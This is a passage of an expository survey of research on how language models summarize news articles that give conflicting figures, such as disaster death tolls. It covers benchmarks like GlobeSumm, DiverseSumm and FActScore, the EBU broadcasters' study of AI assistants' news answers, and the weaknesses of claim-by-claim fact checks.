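The strongest models now answer most questions about event coreference correctly when someone shows them the two mentions. Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Single- to Cross-Document*, tested this on Chinese-language news. The models had to decide whether two mentions referred to the same event, so guessing would give about 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a selection of models:

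| Model | Both mentions in one article | Mentions in two articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 90.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0 | 74.0 |

The drop between the columns is small for the best models and large for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model of the kind a company might use to process thousands of articles a day. Wen and colleagues suspect that different articles describe the same event so differently that the model fails to identify it as the same event.

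Ten articles about one event form 45 pairs, so a model with 96% accuracy would still misjudge one or two of them. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the test over-represents pairs that GPT-4o initially got wrong. Several of the tested models were also used to help produce the answer key, although people then reviewed every question.

Specialised systems do well too. Yao and colleagues' program scores 88.4 out of 100 on ECB+ and 85.2 on a collection of articles about gun violence. The score accounts for both missed and false links. But Zhukova and colleagues found that the wording in ECB+ is among the least varied of the 12 collections they compared, and earlier work showed that systems trained on one collection did poorly on others.

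A summarizer gets whole articles and has to find the matching passages itself, which is much harder. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (Hossain and Karmaker, 2026) tested 14 open models, none larger than 35 billion parameters, on pairs of texts about the same subject, including news reports of disasters and attacks. The models had to list every pair of passages that conveyed the same information. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 61 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong pairs. When the researchers supplied the pairs and asked only how the passages in each pair were related, even small models did much better. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, which had produced long deliberations but no better lists in a trial.

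Training on thousands of examples helped more, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's scores for finding shared and conflicting passages by roughly 19 to 28 points. Hossain and Karmaker still consider the results unsatisfactory.

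## Articles that disagree: the GlobeSumm test and its successors

A program that has grouped the right articles still has to decide what to write when they give different figures. GlobeSumm, the collection that Ye and colleagues published in 2024, comes with written rules for that decision. It contains 4,687 articles in 26 languages about 370 events, all from May to October 2023. Five people checked 18,787 candidate articles by hand, about a quarter of which ended up in the collection.

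Language models wrote the reference summaries. GPT-3.5 broke each article into short sentences and translated them into the language of the summary. GPT-4 then compared the running summary with the next article and listed repetitions, omissions and conflicts. For each conflict, it gave a cause and a way to resolve it, and then it wrote a new running summary. This produced one summary for each article after the first, so an event with ten articles has nine summaries. The whole collection has 4,317.

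### Five causes, five rules

The remedy depends on what the model attributes the conflict to. The last column of the table applies each rule to the death toll in the made-up factory fire, which three articles report as 12, then 15, then 14 after the coroner's correction.

| Cause | Rule | Possible result for the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Update over time | give the later information and do not mention the earlier | "14 people died." |
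| Differing viewpoints | keep both and stay neutral | "The coroner counts 14 dead, city officials 15." |
| Language or culture | reconcile the versions so that both make sense | does not apply |
| Error in an article | correct it from the other articles or from common knowledge | "14 people died." |
| Anything else | cover all versions with one general statement | "More than ten people died." |

Ye and colleagues illustrate the first rule with floods and landslides in western Rwanda. One article gave a death toll of 109, citing the Rwandan broadcaster. A later article reported that the toll had increased to 129, citing local authorities. Under the rule, the summary gives only 129. This suits a rising toll because rescuers usually find more bodies in the days after a flood, the second article presents its number as an update of the first, and a reader loses little by not seeing the old one.

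The same rule works badly for a revision that someone disputes. Suppose the families of the factory workers have a list of 15 names and reject the coroner's count of 14. If the model classifies the difference as an update, it writes "14 people died", and the reader never learns of the dispute. If it classifies the difference as one of viewpoint, both numbers appear. The two sentences the model compares may not show which classification is right.

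Overwriting also requires identifying which figure is newer. GlobeSumm's program processes articles in order of publication, but a later article can contain an older count, as CNN's did after the earthquake in Central America. The instructions to GPT-4 label the two texts only as news report 1 and news report 2, with no field for a date. Later steps also have no record of figures the program has dropped from the running summary. If a slow outlet repeats the toll of 12 on the third day, the model receives a summary with "14" and a newer article with "12", and it may replace the correct number with one it had already discarded.

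The example of conflicting viewpoints pairs a report that Israeli soldiers had killed "three Palestinian terrorists" with the Palestinian prime minister's accusation that Israel was committing crimes. The two sentences describe an event differently, and the obvious solution is to quote both sides. A summary may also need to give both sides' casualty figures in a war, because each side may count differently and has an interest in the result.

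The other two specific rules are easy to apply to Ye and colleagues' examples but harder to apply to a death toll. Converting won to euros removes the conflict over the German grant, and anyone who knows what the Richter scale measures can correct the article about Hurricane Otis. But general knowledge can't settle whether 14 or 15 people died in a particular fire, so a model that "corrects" such a number is guessing. The rule allowing such corrections also permits the model to add facts from its training, so a summary that follows it can contain a detail that no article reported.

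The general statement is the fallback for conflicts that the model cannot explain or resolve. "More than ten people died" is true whichever of the three counts is right, and every article supports it. But it gives the reader none of the counts and hides the disagreement between the sources, even though the model could not resolve it. "Between 12 and 15 people died, according to different reports" would be just as safe and would preserve that information.

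### How GlobeSumm scores a conflict

To grade other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared their summaries with the conflicts that GPT-4 had found. It marked each conflict as resolved, unresolved or absent from the summary. Ye and colleagues then calculated

score = resolved ÷ (resolved + unresolved + 0.2 × ln(absent + e))

where e is about 2.718. The formula makes it cheap to avoid a subject. Suppose the articles conflict on ten points. A summary that resolves six and mishandles four scores 6 ÷ 10.2, or 59%. A summary that resolves six and never touches the other four scores 6 ÷ 6.38, or 94%. A program could therefore raise its score by leaving out the death toll whenever the articles disagree about it.

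The three main models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna 7B and ChatGLM3 6B, are long outdated. They scored between 53 and 59% with every combination of methods. Adding the rules to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's average from 57 to 54% when it summarized all the articles at once, but raised it from 55.5 to 56.5% when it merged them two at a time. The rules seem to help only capable models. Among versions of Llama 2, they lowered the smallest model's score by 4.9 points and raised the largest model's by 3.3.

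Conflicts of viewpoint caused most of the errors. Ye and colleagues sort conflicts into five categories by cause, and a disputed toll can fall under several of them, so they do not score conflicting numbers separately.

### What people and GPT-4 found in 50 pairs of articles

Three of the researchers also checked how well GPT-4 had identified the conflicts. They read 50 randomly chosen pairs of articles, each pair about one event, and listed every repetition, omission and conflict. Their counts ranged from 189 to 197 for repetitions, 481 to 491 for omissions and 39 to 45 for conflicts. On average, a pair repeated about four facts and disagreed on about one.

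GPT-4 did about as well as the researchers on repetitions and omissions, and its recall on conflicts was almost twice theirs. Recall normally cannot exceed 100%, but Ye and colleagues changed the definition to

recall = (conflicts on the human list that GPT-4 found + extra conflicts that people accepted on inspection) ÷ all conflicts on the human list

If the list had 45 conflicts, and GPT-4 found 40 of them plus 45 more that people accepted, its recall would be 85 ÷ 45, or 189%. The human lists count as 100% by definition. GPT-4 also proposed 93 ways of resolving conflicts in the 50 pairs, roughly twice the number of conflicts on any researcher's list. The researchers judged 90 of the 93 correct, meaning reasonable and in line with the rules. They did not check whether the rules themselves serve readers well.

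This is some evidence that people overlook conflicts even under good conditions. The three readers knew what to look for and had both articles in front of them, yet they missed many conflicts that GPT-4 pointed out and that they then accepted as real. They agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they tended to find the same conflicts.

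But the size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers wrote the rules, made the lists and did the inspection themselves. GPT-4 may also have split one disagreement into several, or listed differences that a person would think too small to record. And the check involved no ordinary readers. If a summary gives only one toll, even a very attentive reader who hasn't seen the articles can't tell that they disagree about it.

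### Faithful summaries that leave out the disagreement

Before GlobeSumm, *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang, Laban and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the disagreement between articles remains in a summary. Its collection, DiverseSumm, contains 245 stories from Google News, with ten articles each. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote questions about every story, extracted the answers from each article and discarded questions whose answers did not differ. People then checked the rest. On average, each story has 2.5 questions and each question has 3.4 different answers.

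Human raters found that 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries were faithful to the articles, but that the summaries covered only 37% of the differing answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 98% and 36%. The researchers had tuned the prompts to bring out as many of the answers as possible, so a lack of instructions does not explain the low coverage.

Each question has 3.4 answers on average, so a summary that gave one answer to every question would cover about 29%. GPT-4's 37% amounts to an average of about 1.25 answers per question. Its coverage may not have been that even, but the figure is close to what it would get by choosing one answer to each question and leaving out the others without saying so. Guan's finding that an ordinary model gave both sides of only 18% of conflicts apparently comes from the same 245 stories, but with a stricter standard that also required a correct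 source for each side.

These models date from 2023, and GPT-4 could not read all ten articles at once, so it worked from five sentences selected from each. DiverseSumm also counts any difference in opinion or emphasis and has no separate score for numbers. The distinction between the two percentages still matters, because a summary can have almost no unsupported sentences and still omit most of what the sources disagree about.

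### Asking a question that has several answers

A more direct way to observe a silent choice is to plant incompatible statements in a long text and ask about them. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) inserted three statements into 5,000 words from Wikipedia, each naming a different capital for the invented country of Xaltruvia: Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith. They then asked for the capital without warning that the text contradicted itself.

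Averaged over ten models, 82.6% of the answers gave one name, 14.2% mentioned more than one, and 3.1% declined to answer or expressed uncertainty. Gemma 2 9B gave a single name in 98% of its answers and GPT-4.1 nano in 97%, while Qwen2.5 32B had the lowest rate, at 65%. In a preliminary trial with 50 texts, the larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 consistently detected the contradiction and usually declined to pick a name. Kurfalı and Östling left them out of the main experiment because of this consistency and for budget reasons, so the 82.6% average describes mostly small models.

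Repetition strongly influenced which name a model chose. In the baseline layout, mentioning a name five times instead of once multiplied the odds that the model chose it by about 28 for GPT-4o mini and 10 for GPT-4.1 nano. If the same happens with news, five copies of an agency's morning story could outweigh one article with the corrected toll. The effect of a name's position varied by model, and some models favoured certain invented names for no evident reason.

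Kurfali (2026) later called this behaviour "conflict blindness". The model gives an answer that one part of the text supports, unlike a hallucination, but ignores equally well-supported evidence against it. A summary does the same when it gives one of the conflicting versions without mentioning the disagreement.

The problem appears to persist in newer models. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the experiment with real news articles and 12 models, including GPT-5.2. They inserted two sentences into articles on a fitting topic, such as a report on the country music industry. Each sentence named a different person as the original lead singer of an invented band. The articles were in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, usually two languages at a time.

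GPT-5.2 never gave both names in 2,400 mixed-language trials with about 1,000 words of text. It did so 13 times with about 25,000 words. The prompt ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name, which gave the model little opportunity to mention a conflict. When the researchers removed that sentence, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 short trials, or 37%. GPT-5 nano did so in 12% of the short trials and 0.4% of the long ones.

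The jump from 0 to 37% suggests that much of the silence comes from the requested format. News products that use one-sentence summaries may impose a similar limit. The remaining 63% are harder to excuse, because the text was only about 1,000 words long and nothing in the prompt prevented the model from naming both people. Östling and Kurfalı used the lowest reasoning setting, and they caution that the results may not hold for the best models at full effort. They also cite work in which top models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them.

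The language of an article mattered in a minority of cases. Most models chose the name from the Russian article less often than chance, even though they had no comparable trouble with Russian texts on their own, and GPT-5.2 usually preferred English. Ye and colleagues had likewise found that older models drew more on English and Spanish articles than on Hindi, Greek or Hebrew ones. When the most accurate toll appears only in the local press, such a preference could keep it out of the summary.

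Both experiments used only names. A model might handle "15 dead" and "14 dead" differently, because it can read the numbers as successive counts, add them up or replace them with "more than ten", which it can't do with the names of two lead singers.

### Whether the model noticed

A model that gives only one of two conflicting figures may have missed the other, or it may have detected it and left it out. Hossain and Karmaker came close to testing the first possibility by having models list every pair of conflicting passages in two texts. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 49 out of 100 on conflicts, 61 on shared information and more than 75 on information found in only one text. The main difficulty with conflicts, as with shared information, was locating the two passages that belong together.

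The collection has about 22,500 pairs of texts. Before filtering, it included 8,000 pairs of news articles about disasters, accidents, armed conflicts and attacks, and the rest were peer reviews and political articles. Language models produced the answer key, and three of them voted on every proposed conflict between texts. When people checked 120 pairs, their agreement with the key was lowest for such conflicts, at 83%.

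Hossain and Karmaker dropped pairs of nearly identical news articles to avoid trivial comparisons. This probably removed agency updates on disasters in which only the death toll had changed. They also put all conflicts in one category, so a wrong toll counts the same as a disputed motive, and the scores do not show how well the models find conflicting numbers. The models only had to list passages, so the study did not test whether they would report a conflict in a summary.

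Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for signs of conflicts in the models' internal activity. For each type of conflict in their collection of 5,781 examples, ContextConflict, they made a second version without the conflict, mostly by removing the sources that disagreed. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart from a model's internal activity while it read them. For most types, the classifier scored above 0.85 in the middle and later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-OSS 20B showed similar patterns.

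The researchers conclude that the models are internally aware of conflicts. However, if the version without the conflict contains fewer sources, the classifier may partly be recognising a shorter text. The result still fits the second possibility, that models detect many conflicts but do not report them.

The models' written answers were less encouraging. Half of ContextConflict consists of questions with one right answer. In the part on change over time, two statements were each true at a different date, and the model had to say, for example, who employed someone in a given year. GPT-5 did best, with 68% correct, while Llama 3.1 8B got 19.5%. The questions are not about casualty figures, but GlobeSumm's rule on overwriting depends on the same skill.

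In the other half, the models summarized sources that differed in viewpoint, in level of detail, or in which of several people with the same name they described. The viewpoint examples include news articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Yang and colleagues scored these summaries for faithfulness and for balance. They measured balance with a small separate model that estimates how much each source contributed to the wording. The balance score runs from 0 (equal shares) to 100 (everything from one source), and the seven models scored between 30 and 37 on the viewpoint examples.

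All of them leaned towards the first source. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized texts about people who shared a name, the first source accounted for 69% of the measured contributions, although examples had about three sources on average. If a news program supplies articles in order of publication, the oldest article comes first, and it has the most outdated toll. None of the six types of conflict is numerical, so it is untested whether the preference extends to the choice between two figures.

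Neither score measures whether the summary mentions the disagreement. The merged figure "15 dead and 52 injured" might even count as well balanced, since it draws on two articles.

### What a correct summary would contain

The tests would score the sentence "Fourteen people died" differently. It follows GlobeSumm's rule exactly. By DiverseSumm's standard it covers only one of three answers, and it would do badly on ContextConflict's balance score because it relies on article C alone. *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* introduces another test, ConfRAG, a set of 1,814 real questions with passages from the web. The sources openly contradict one another on 57% of the questions. A model has to group the differing answers, cover all of them and give the reasons behind each.

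When articles disagree about a death toll, the reasons for the discrepancy are probably the most useful part of a summary. A reader who sees "14 or 15 dead" cannot tell which number to believe unless they also learn that officials had counted a victim twice.

Listing every figure would be excessive, though. By the second day of a disaster, the articles may contain a dozen tolls, most of them out of date. The summary can drop an earlier figure if a later report presents its own as an update, as in Rwanda, and nobody disputes the change. It should keep the earlier figure, with its source, if the toll has fallen, if someone disputes the revision, or if two organisations published different counts at about the same time. If figures are not comparable, the summary only has to say what each one covers.

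Written this way, a summary of the factory fire would read: "Fourteen people died, according to the coroner, who found that officials had counted one victim twice in an earlier toll of 15. The hospital reports 52 injured, a figure that now includes people treated for smoke at the gate." It leaves out the first toll of 12, which readers don't need. If there is room for only one line, "14 dead, revised down from 15" still shows that the number changed.

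## The Myanmar earthquake death toll in the European broadcasters' study

In the experiments on conflicting articles, researchers chose the texts that the models read. People who ask a consumer assistant such as ChatGPT about the news usually don't supply any articles. The assistant can search the web, pick some pages and condense them into a short multi-document summary of sources the user didn't choose. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters tested how well assistants answer questions about the news. One question was how many people had died in the earthquake in Myanmar two months earlier.

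The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated the study, and the BBC led it. The results appeared in October 2025 in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

### How the journalists rated the answers

The broadcasters, from 18 countries and working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760 in all. Some answers were lost because an assistant refused, a broadcaster failed to generate a response or a reviewer was unavailable, which left 2,709.

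Reviewers looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own judgements. They called an issue significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so a death toll copied faithfully from an old article could count as an error. Most of the summary tests described earlier measured only faithfulness and would not have counted this as an error.

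45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The accuracy figure includes wrong quotations. Without them, 464 answers (17%) had significant factual errors, based on the published counts. Another 31% had minor inaccuracies.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts, without quotations | Context |
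|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini ranked last overall because of its sourcing, but it had the lowest share of significant factual errors. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which assistant is most likely to get a death toll right. Copilot most often left out necessary context because its answers were the shortest, according to the Swedish broadcaster SVT.

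The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gave 45% in its headline as how often assistants misrepresent the news. That overstates the result, because the study also counted a correct answer as having a significant issue if it didn't link to a specific page. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15% misrepresented it through a significant factual error or a wrong quotation.

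### The answers about Myanmar

To find out which questions were hardest, the EBU counted all significant issues other than sourcing. Of the answers about the Myanmar death toll, 47% had such an issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. No question had more than 92 answers, so these percentages correspond to at most about 43 and 8 answers.

Unlike the number of host countries, which is the same in every article, the death toll depends on when the article appeared. Atkinson (2025), in *AI-generated videos go viral after deadly Myanmar earthquake*, reported that the magnitude 7.7 earthquake hit central Myanmar on 28 March 2025, near Mandalay, the country's second-largest city. Soon afterwards, the United States Geological Survey (USGS), which monitors earthquakes, published a forecast that included a possible toll of 10,000 to 100,000. While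 the count was still rising, Full Fact's *Compilation video claiming to show Myanmar earthquake damage is likely AI* put the reported toll at over 2,700 in Myanmar and 21 in Thailand. The story had largely stopped developing by the time the broadcasters asked their question, but an assistant searching the web could still find articles from every stage.

The earthquake also killed people in Thailand, so "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" can mean deaths in Myanmar or all deaths from the earthquake. Finding the total requires adding the two countries' counts. Unlike in the factory-fire example, adding them is correct here because they cover different countries.

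The published comments on the Myanmar answers mostly concern the forecast. Perplexity's answer to the Italian broadcaster Rai gave the USGS range and added that the figures had not been officially confirmed. This makes the range sound like a count awaiting confirmation, when it was an estimate made just after the earthquake. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE said the USGS had initially estimated that the toll could exceed 10,000. RTVE objected that the answer did not indicate how likely this was, and suggested saying that the USGS model gave a 35% probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. That range excludes tolls above 100,000, so the probability of more than 10,000 deaths could be higher than 35%.

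These are errors of missing context. White and colleagues' check of whether a number is confirmed or projected would have caught both of them.

According to a third comment, Perplexity attached 19 links to its answer for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK but referred to only three of them in the text. A reader looking for a number's source could easily open the wrong article. The 47% does not include this kind of problem.

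The EBU reports that all four assistants struggled to answer the question accurately, in several languages. It does not quote any wrong toll, give the toll reviewers accepted as correct, or say how many answers were outdated. Outdated tolls were probably common, because the EBU names outdated information as one of the most frequent accuracy problems and discusses Myanmar in that context.

It is less clear whether assistants also mixed death tolls from different days. Yle observed that, on developing stories, assistants "often combine information from articles published at different times" and that this can mislead readers. This is the closest the study comes to describing a merged figure, but Yle was writing about developing stories in general and did not cite an answer about the Myanmar earthquake.

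### Similar errors on other questions

An answer to another question shows this kind of error more clearly. Copilot told CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a 2023 article, but Sweden had joined in 2024 and the alliance had 32 members. Like the figure in "15 died" after the coroner's correction, the answer matched its source but was false.

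Copilot also told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025. Because the outdated fact and the newer one appear in the same answer, a reader can see that something is wrong.

ChatGPT made an error that a reader could hardly have noticed when it told VRT, a Belgian broadcaster, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but researchers had recorded 219 events and had enough information to study only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25. The answer therefore gave a share of 11% instead of 86%. This resembles a merged figure made by recombination, although both numbers came from a single source that did not contradict itself.

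In another error, ChatGPT told the BBC that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", when seven was the figure for the UK alone.

The study's companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the errors into 38 types. These include outdated information, a wrong order of events (such as confusion between two editions of the same event), and the omission of important details, but none is specifically about sources that give conflicting figures. A reviewer who found "15 dead and 52 injured" in an answer would have had to file it under one of the existing types, and a later reader of the data could not tell it apart from an ordinary outdated toll.

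### Why 47% is not a rate of merged figures

Suppose one assistant gives an early toll of 2,700, another gives the latest toll but adds the USGS forecast without explaining it, and a third combines the latest number of dead with the first day's number of injured. All three answers may have a significant issue, but only the third contains a merged figure. The 47% includes all such answers, along with any that had a wrong quotation or an unsuitable opinion.

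Some merged figures may also be missing from the 47%. If a reviewer considered the mistake minor, the answer went into the category "some issues". Reviewers may have missed others, since finding them required comparing an answer with several articles. The journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

The assistants may not have combined articles at all. An assistant could give an outdated toll by copying it from a single old article. Identifying a merged figure requires knowing which pages the assistant read, but the broadcasters saved only the links it displayed, which were often incomplete or irrelevant.

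With about 92 answers, chance alone could also shift the percentage by roughly ten points in either direction. Small differences between questions could therefore be due to chance, but the contrast with the World Cup question still holds.

### Objections to the study

Each prompt began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which ordinary users rarely add. The EBU explains that the broadcasters included it to see how assistants treat their journalism. The assistants could still use other publishers, and reviewers did not mark answers down when they did.

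However, the request probably raised the rate of sourcing problems. Gemini often wrote "according to CBC News" or similar without linking to anything by CBC. Reviewers found unverifiable or incorrect claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU acknowledges that Gemini may have been responding to the wording of the prompt. This objection applies less to the Myanmar figure, which leaves out sourcing. Still, the request may have affected which articles an assistant used. One broadcaster's articles may contradict each other less than articles from the whole web, but its archive also contains the death tolls reported in the first days.

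Another objection is that the broadcasters were judging how AI companies use the broadcasters' own work. They want more control over that use. The EBU is pressing regulators to act, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *AI lies!*, an opinion piece on the German start-up site Startbase, quotes the chairman of the German broadcaster ARD, who saw the study as support for ARD's position and called for regulated access to its content.

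As precautions, the organisers hid the assistants' names from reviewers, supplied common instructions with examples, and had each broadcaster's project team check that every significant issue was backed by evidence. But the reviewers still knew they were judging AI. The project teams' check also concentrated on issues already marked as significant, so it was better suited to removing false alarms than to finding missed errors.

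The share of answers with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8 to 40% across broadcasters. Some of this variation may come from differences between languages, and some from how strict the reviewers were. Checking a death toll takes less judgement than assessing an answer's tone, but a reviewer still has to decide whether an old toll is materially misleading.

The study also has no human baseline. Reviewers were not given comparable answers written by journalists, so the results do not show how much worse the assistants were than people. The EBU replies that all media organisations occasionally make errors of this type but have procedures for correcting them. This is a reasonable point about accountability, but it does not establish how often people make the errors. People do make errors when reporting death tolls, as White and colleagues' study of the 2001 earthquake showed. The EBU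 also makes a slip in its own text, where it calls Myanmar the question with the most significant issues, "as noted above", although the list above puts a question about Trump's trade war first, with 48%.

Startbase also objects that the broadcasters used free versions, which do not always search the web, and blames users who don't know this. The EBU chose these versions because most people probably use them. Lack of access to recent pages can explain some outdated answers but not all, since Copilot cited a page for the date of the pope's death and still called him the current pope.

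The age of the models is a more serious limit. The study tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash. By the time it appeared, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT's free users to a version of GPT-5. Newer models have followed, so the error rates are out of date.

### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, so its results offer some evidence of change. Between that test and the international study, the share of AI answers in the BBC's results with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and problems with accuracy from 31% to 25%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini, whose rate of accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

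The BBC rated 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. With samples of this size, chance could explain the drop in accuracy problems but not the overall drop.

The conditions had also changed. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made the second result worse. But the organisers of the international study had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer concerned stories that were still developing, which should have made the second result better. It is unclear which effect was larger.

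### Tests from 2026

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a new benchmark by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. For ten weeks in 2026, the charity asked leading AI models the same questions every day. For this first phase, people rated the repeated answers to 22 questions for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

Asking the same question every day can show whether an error is lasting or occasional. In the broadcasters' study, each assistant answered a question only once for each broadcaster and language. If ChatGPT gave one broadcaster an outdated death toll, it might have given the right one the next day.

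Full Fact reports that the models answered many questions reliably and that none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive topics. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several also gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model gave no coherent answer.

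The questions range from simple facts to civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, so the benchmark does not measure how well newer models handle a changing death toll. Its results suggest that outdated answers are still a problem.

A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, had more favourable results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The EBU study had left out Google's version of these summaries because it often did not appear for current news questions. The chatbots' good results may not carry over to the earthquake death toll, because rejecting a known falsehood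 is a different task from choosing between tolls that were all correct when published.

In 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU was still using the 45% and 31% figures from the first international round, which suggests that no newer ones were available. The same article cites a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before.

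## Why a merged figure can pass a check against its sources: ConflictScore and disaster reports

Journalists in the broadcasters' study could spend hours checking a single answer, so researchers who evaluate thousands of summaries use software instead. The usual program splits a summary into atomic claims, looks for a source that supports each one, and reports the share of claims with support. This works for invented details, which have no source, but a merged figure such as "15 dead and 52 injured" passes because each number comes from a real article.

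### One supporting source is enough

The best-known version of this check comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They had language models write biographies, split the texts into atomic claims and compared each claim with Wikipedia:

score = claims that the source supports ÷ all claims

The early 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. An automatic version of the check came within two points of the human result, which helped make the method popular.

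A summary of the constructed factory fire might make three claims: a fire struck the factory, 15 people died, and 52 were injured. All three articles support the first claim, B supports the second, and C supports the third. The summary scores 3 ÷ 3, or 100%, although no article reports the two figures together. A summary that copied both figures from C would also score 100%. Only the claim "27 died", which adds up death tolls from different articles, would fail.

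Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source contains no conflicting or overlapping information. Wikipedia comes fairly close to meeting the last assumption, but three articles about a developing disaster do not. They therefore warn against using the score with sources that often conflict, although they also suggest news articles as a possible source for checking texts about recent events.

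The equal weighting matters too. If "27 died" appears alongside nine correct but minor claims, the summary scores 90%.

Later versions mostly change which claims they check. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a 2026 comparison, describes two of them. SAFE rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone and drops irrelevant ones, while VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. Neither change would help with the fire, where all three claims are clear, relevant and verifiable. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the original, keeps all three assumptions.

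Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found the same weakness in biographies of people who share a name. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to an American football figure, but the biography scored 100% because Wikipedia supports each date. Chiang and Lee instead group all claims that a reader would take to be about one person and check them against one person's page. This lowered the scores by 8 to 16% for two of the models they tested.

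A similar rule for news would check all the casualty figures in a sentence against a single article. Article B supports "15 died" but not "52 were injured", and article C supports only the injury figure, so the merged figure would fail. But the rule would also reject a legitimate summary that combined the coroner's death toll from one article with the hospital's injury count from another, so a checker would also need a way to identify safe combinations.

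The order of events can mislead in the same way as numbers. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, rearranged the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes so that they implied false causes. FActScore scored 50.5 at telling the originals from the rearranged versions, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o mini, which judged each text as a whole, scored only 64.2. These are older models, and the experiment did not involve conflicting numbers.

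### The same method in a test of news answers

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, used a claim-by-claim check on answers to 3,135 questions about politics and current events. The models could search the web. An AI judge then assessed every claim, with access to the full answer and the web:

| Model | Claims judged false | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
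| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.62% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.30% | 41.1% |

Each claim had to contain a single assertion, so the judge would have assessed "15 died" and "52 were injured" separately. The experts who labelled the validation claims marked only clear contradictions as false and everything else as true, including claims on which there was legitimate disagreement. If the families and the coroner still disputed whether 14 or 15 people had died, a claim giving either number would count as true, even if it didn't mention the dispute.

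The percentages are rough. The experts agreed only moderately with one another (0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), mostly because they differed on how strictly to read a claim. The AI judge tended to reject too many claims, but when a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true, 60% of the judge's rejections were correct or at least arguable.

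### Counting the sources on both sides

A check can take disagreement into account by comparing each claim with every source separately. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, published such a method in June. A language model splits the text into claims and labels each source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. From these labels the program calculates two scores:

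CS-C = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting source ÷ all claims

CS-R = the average, over all claims, of contradicting sources ÷ (supporting + contradicting sources)

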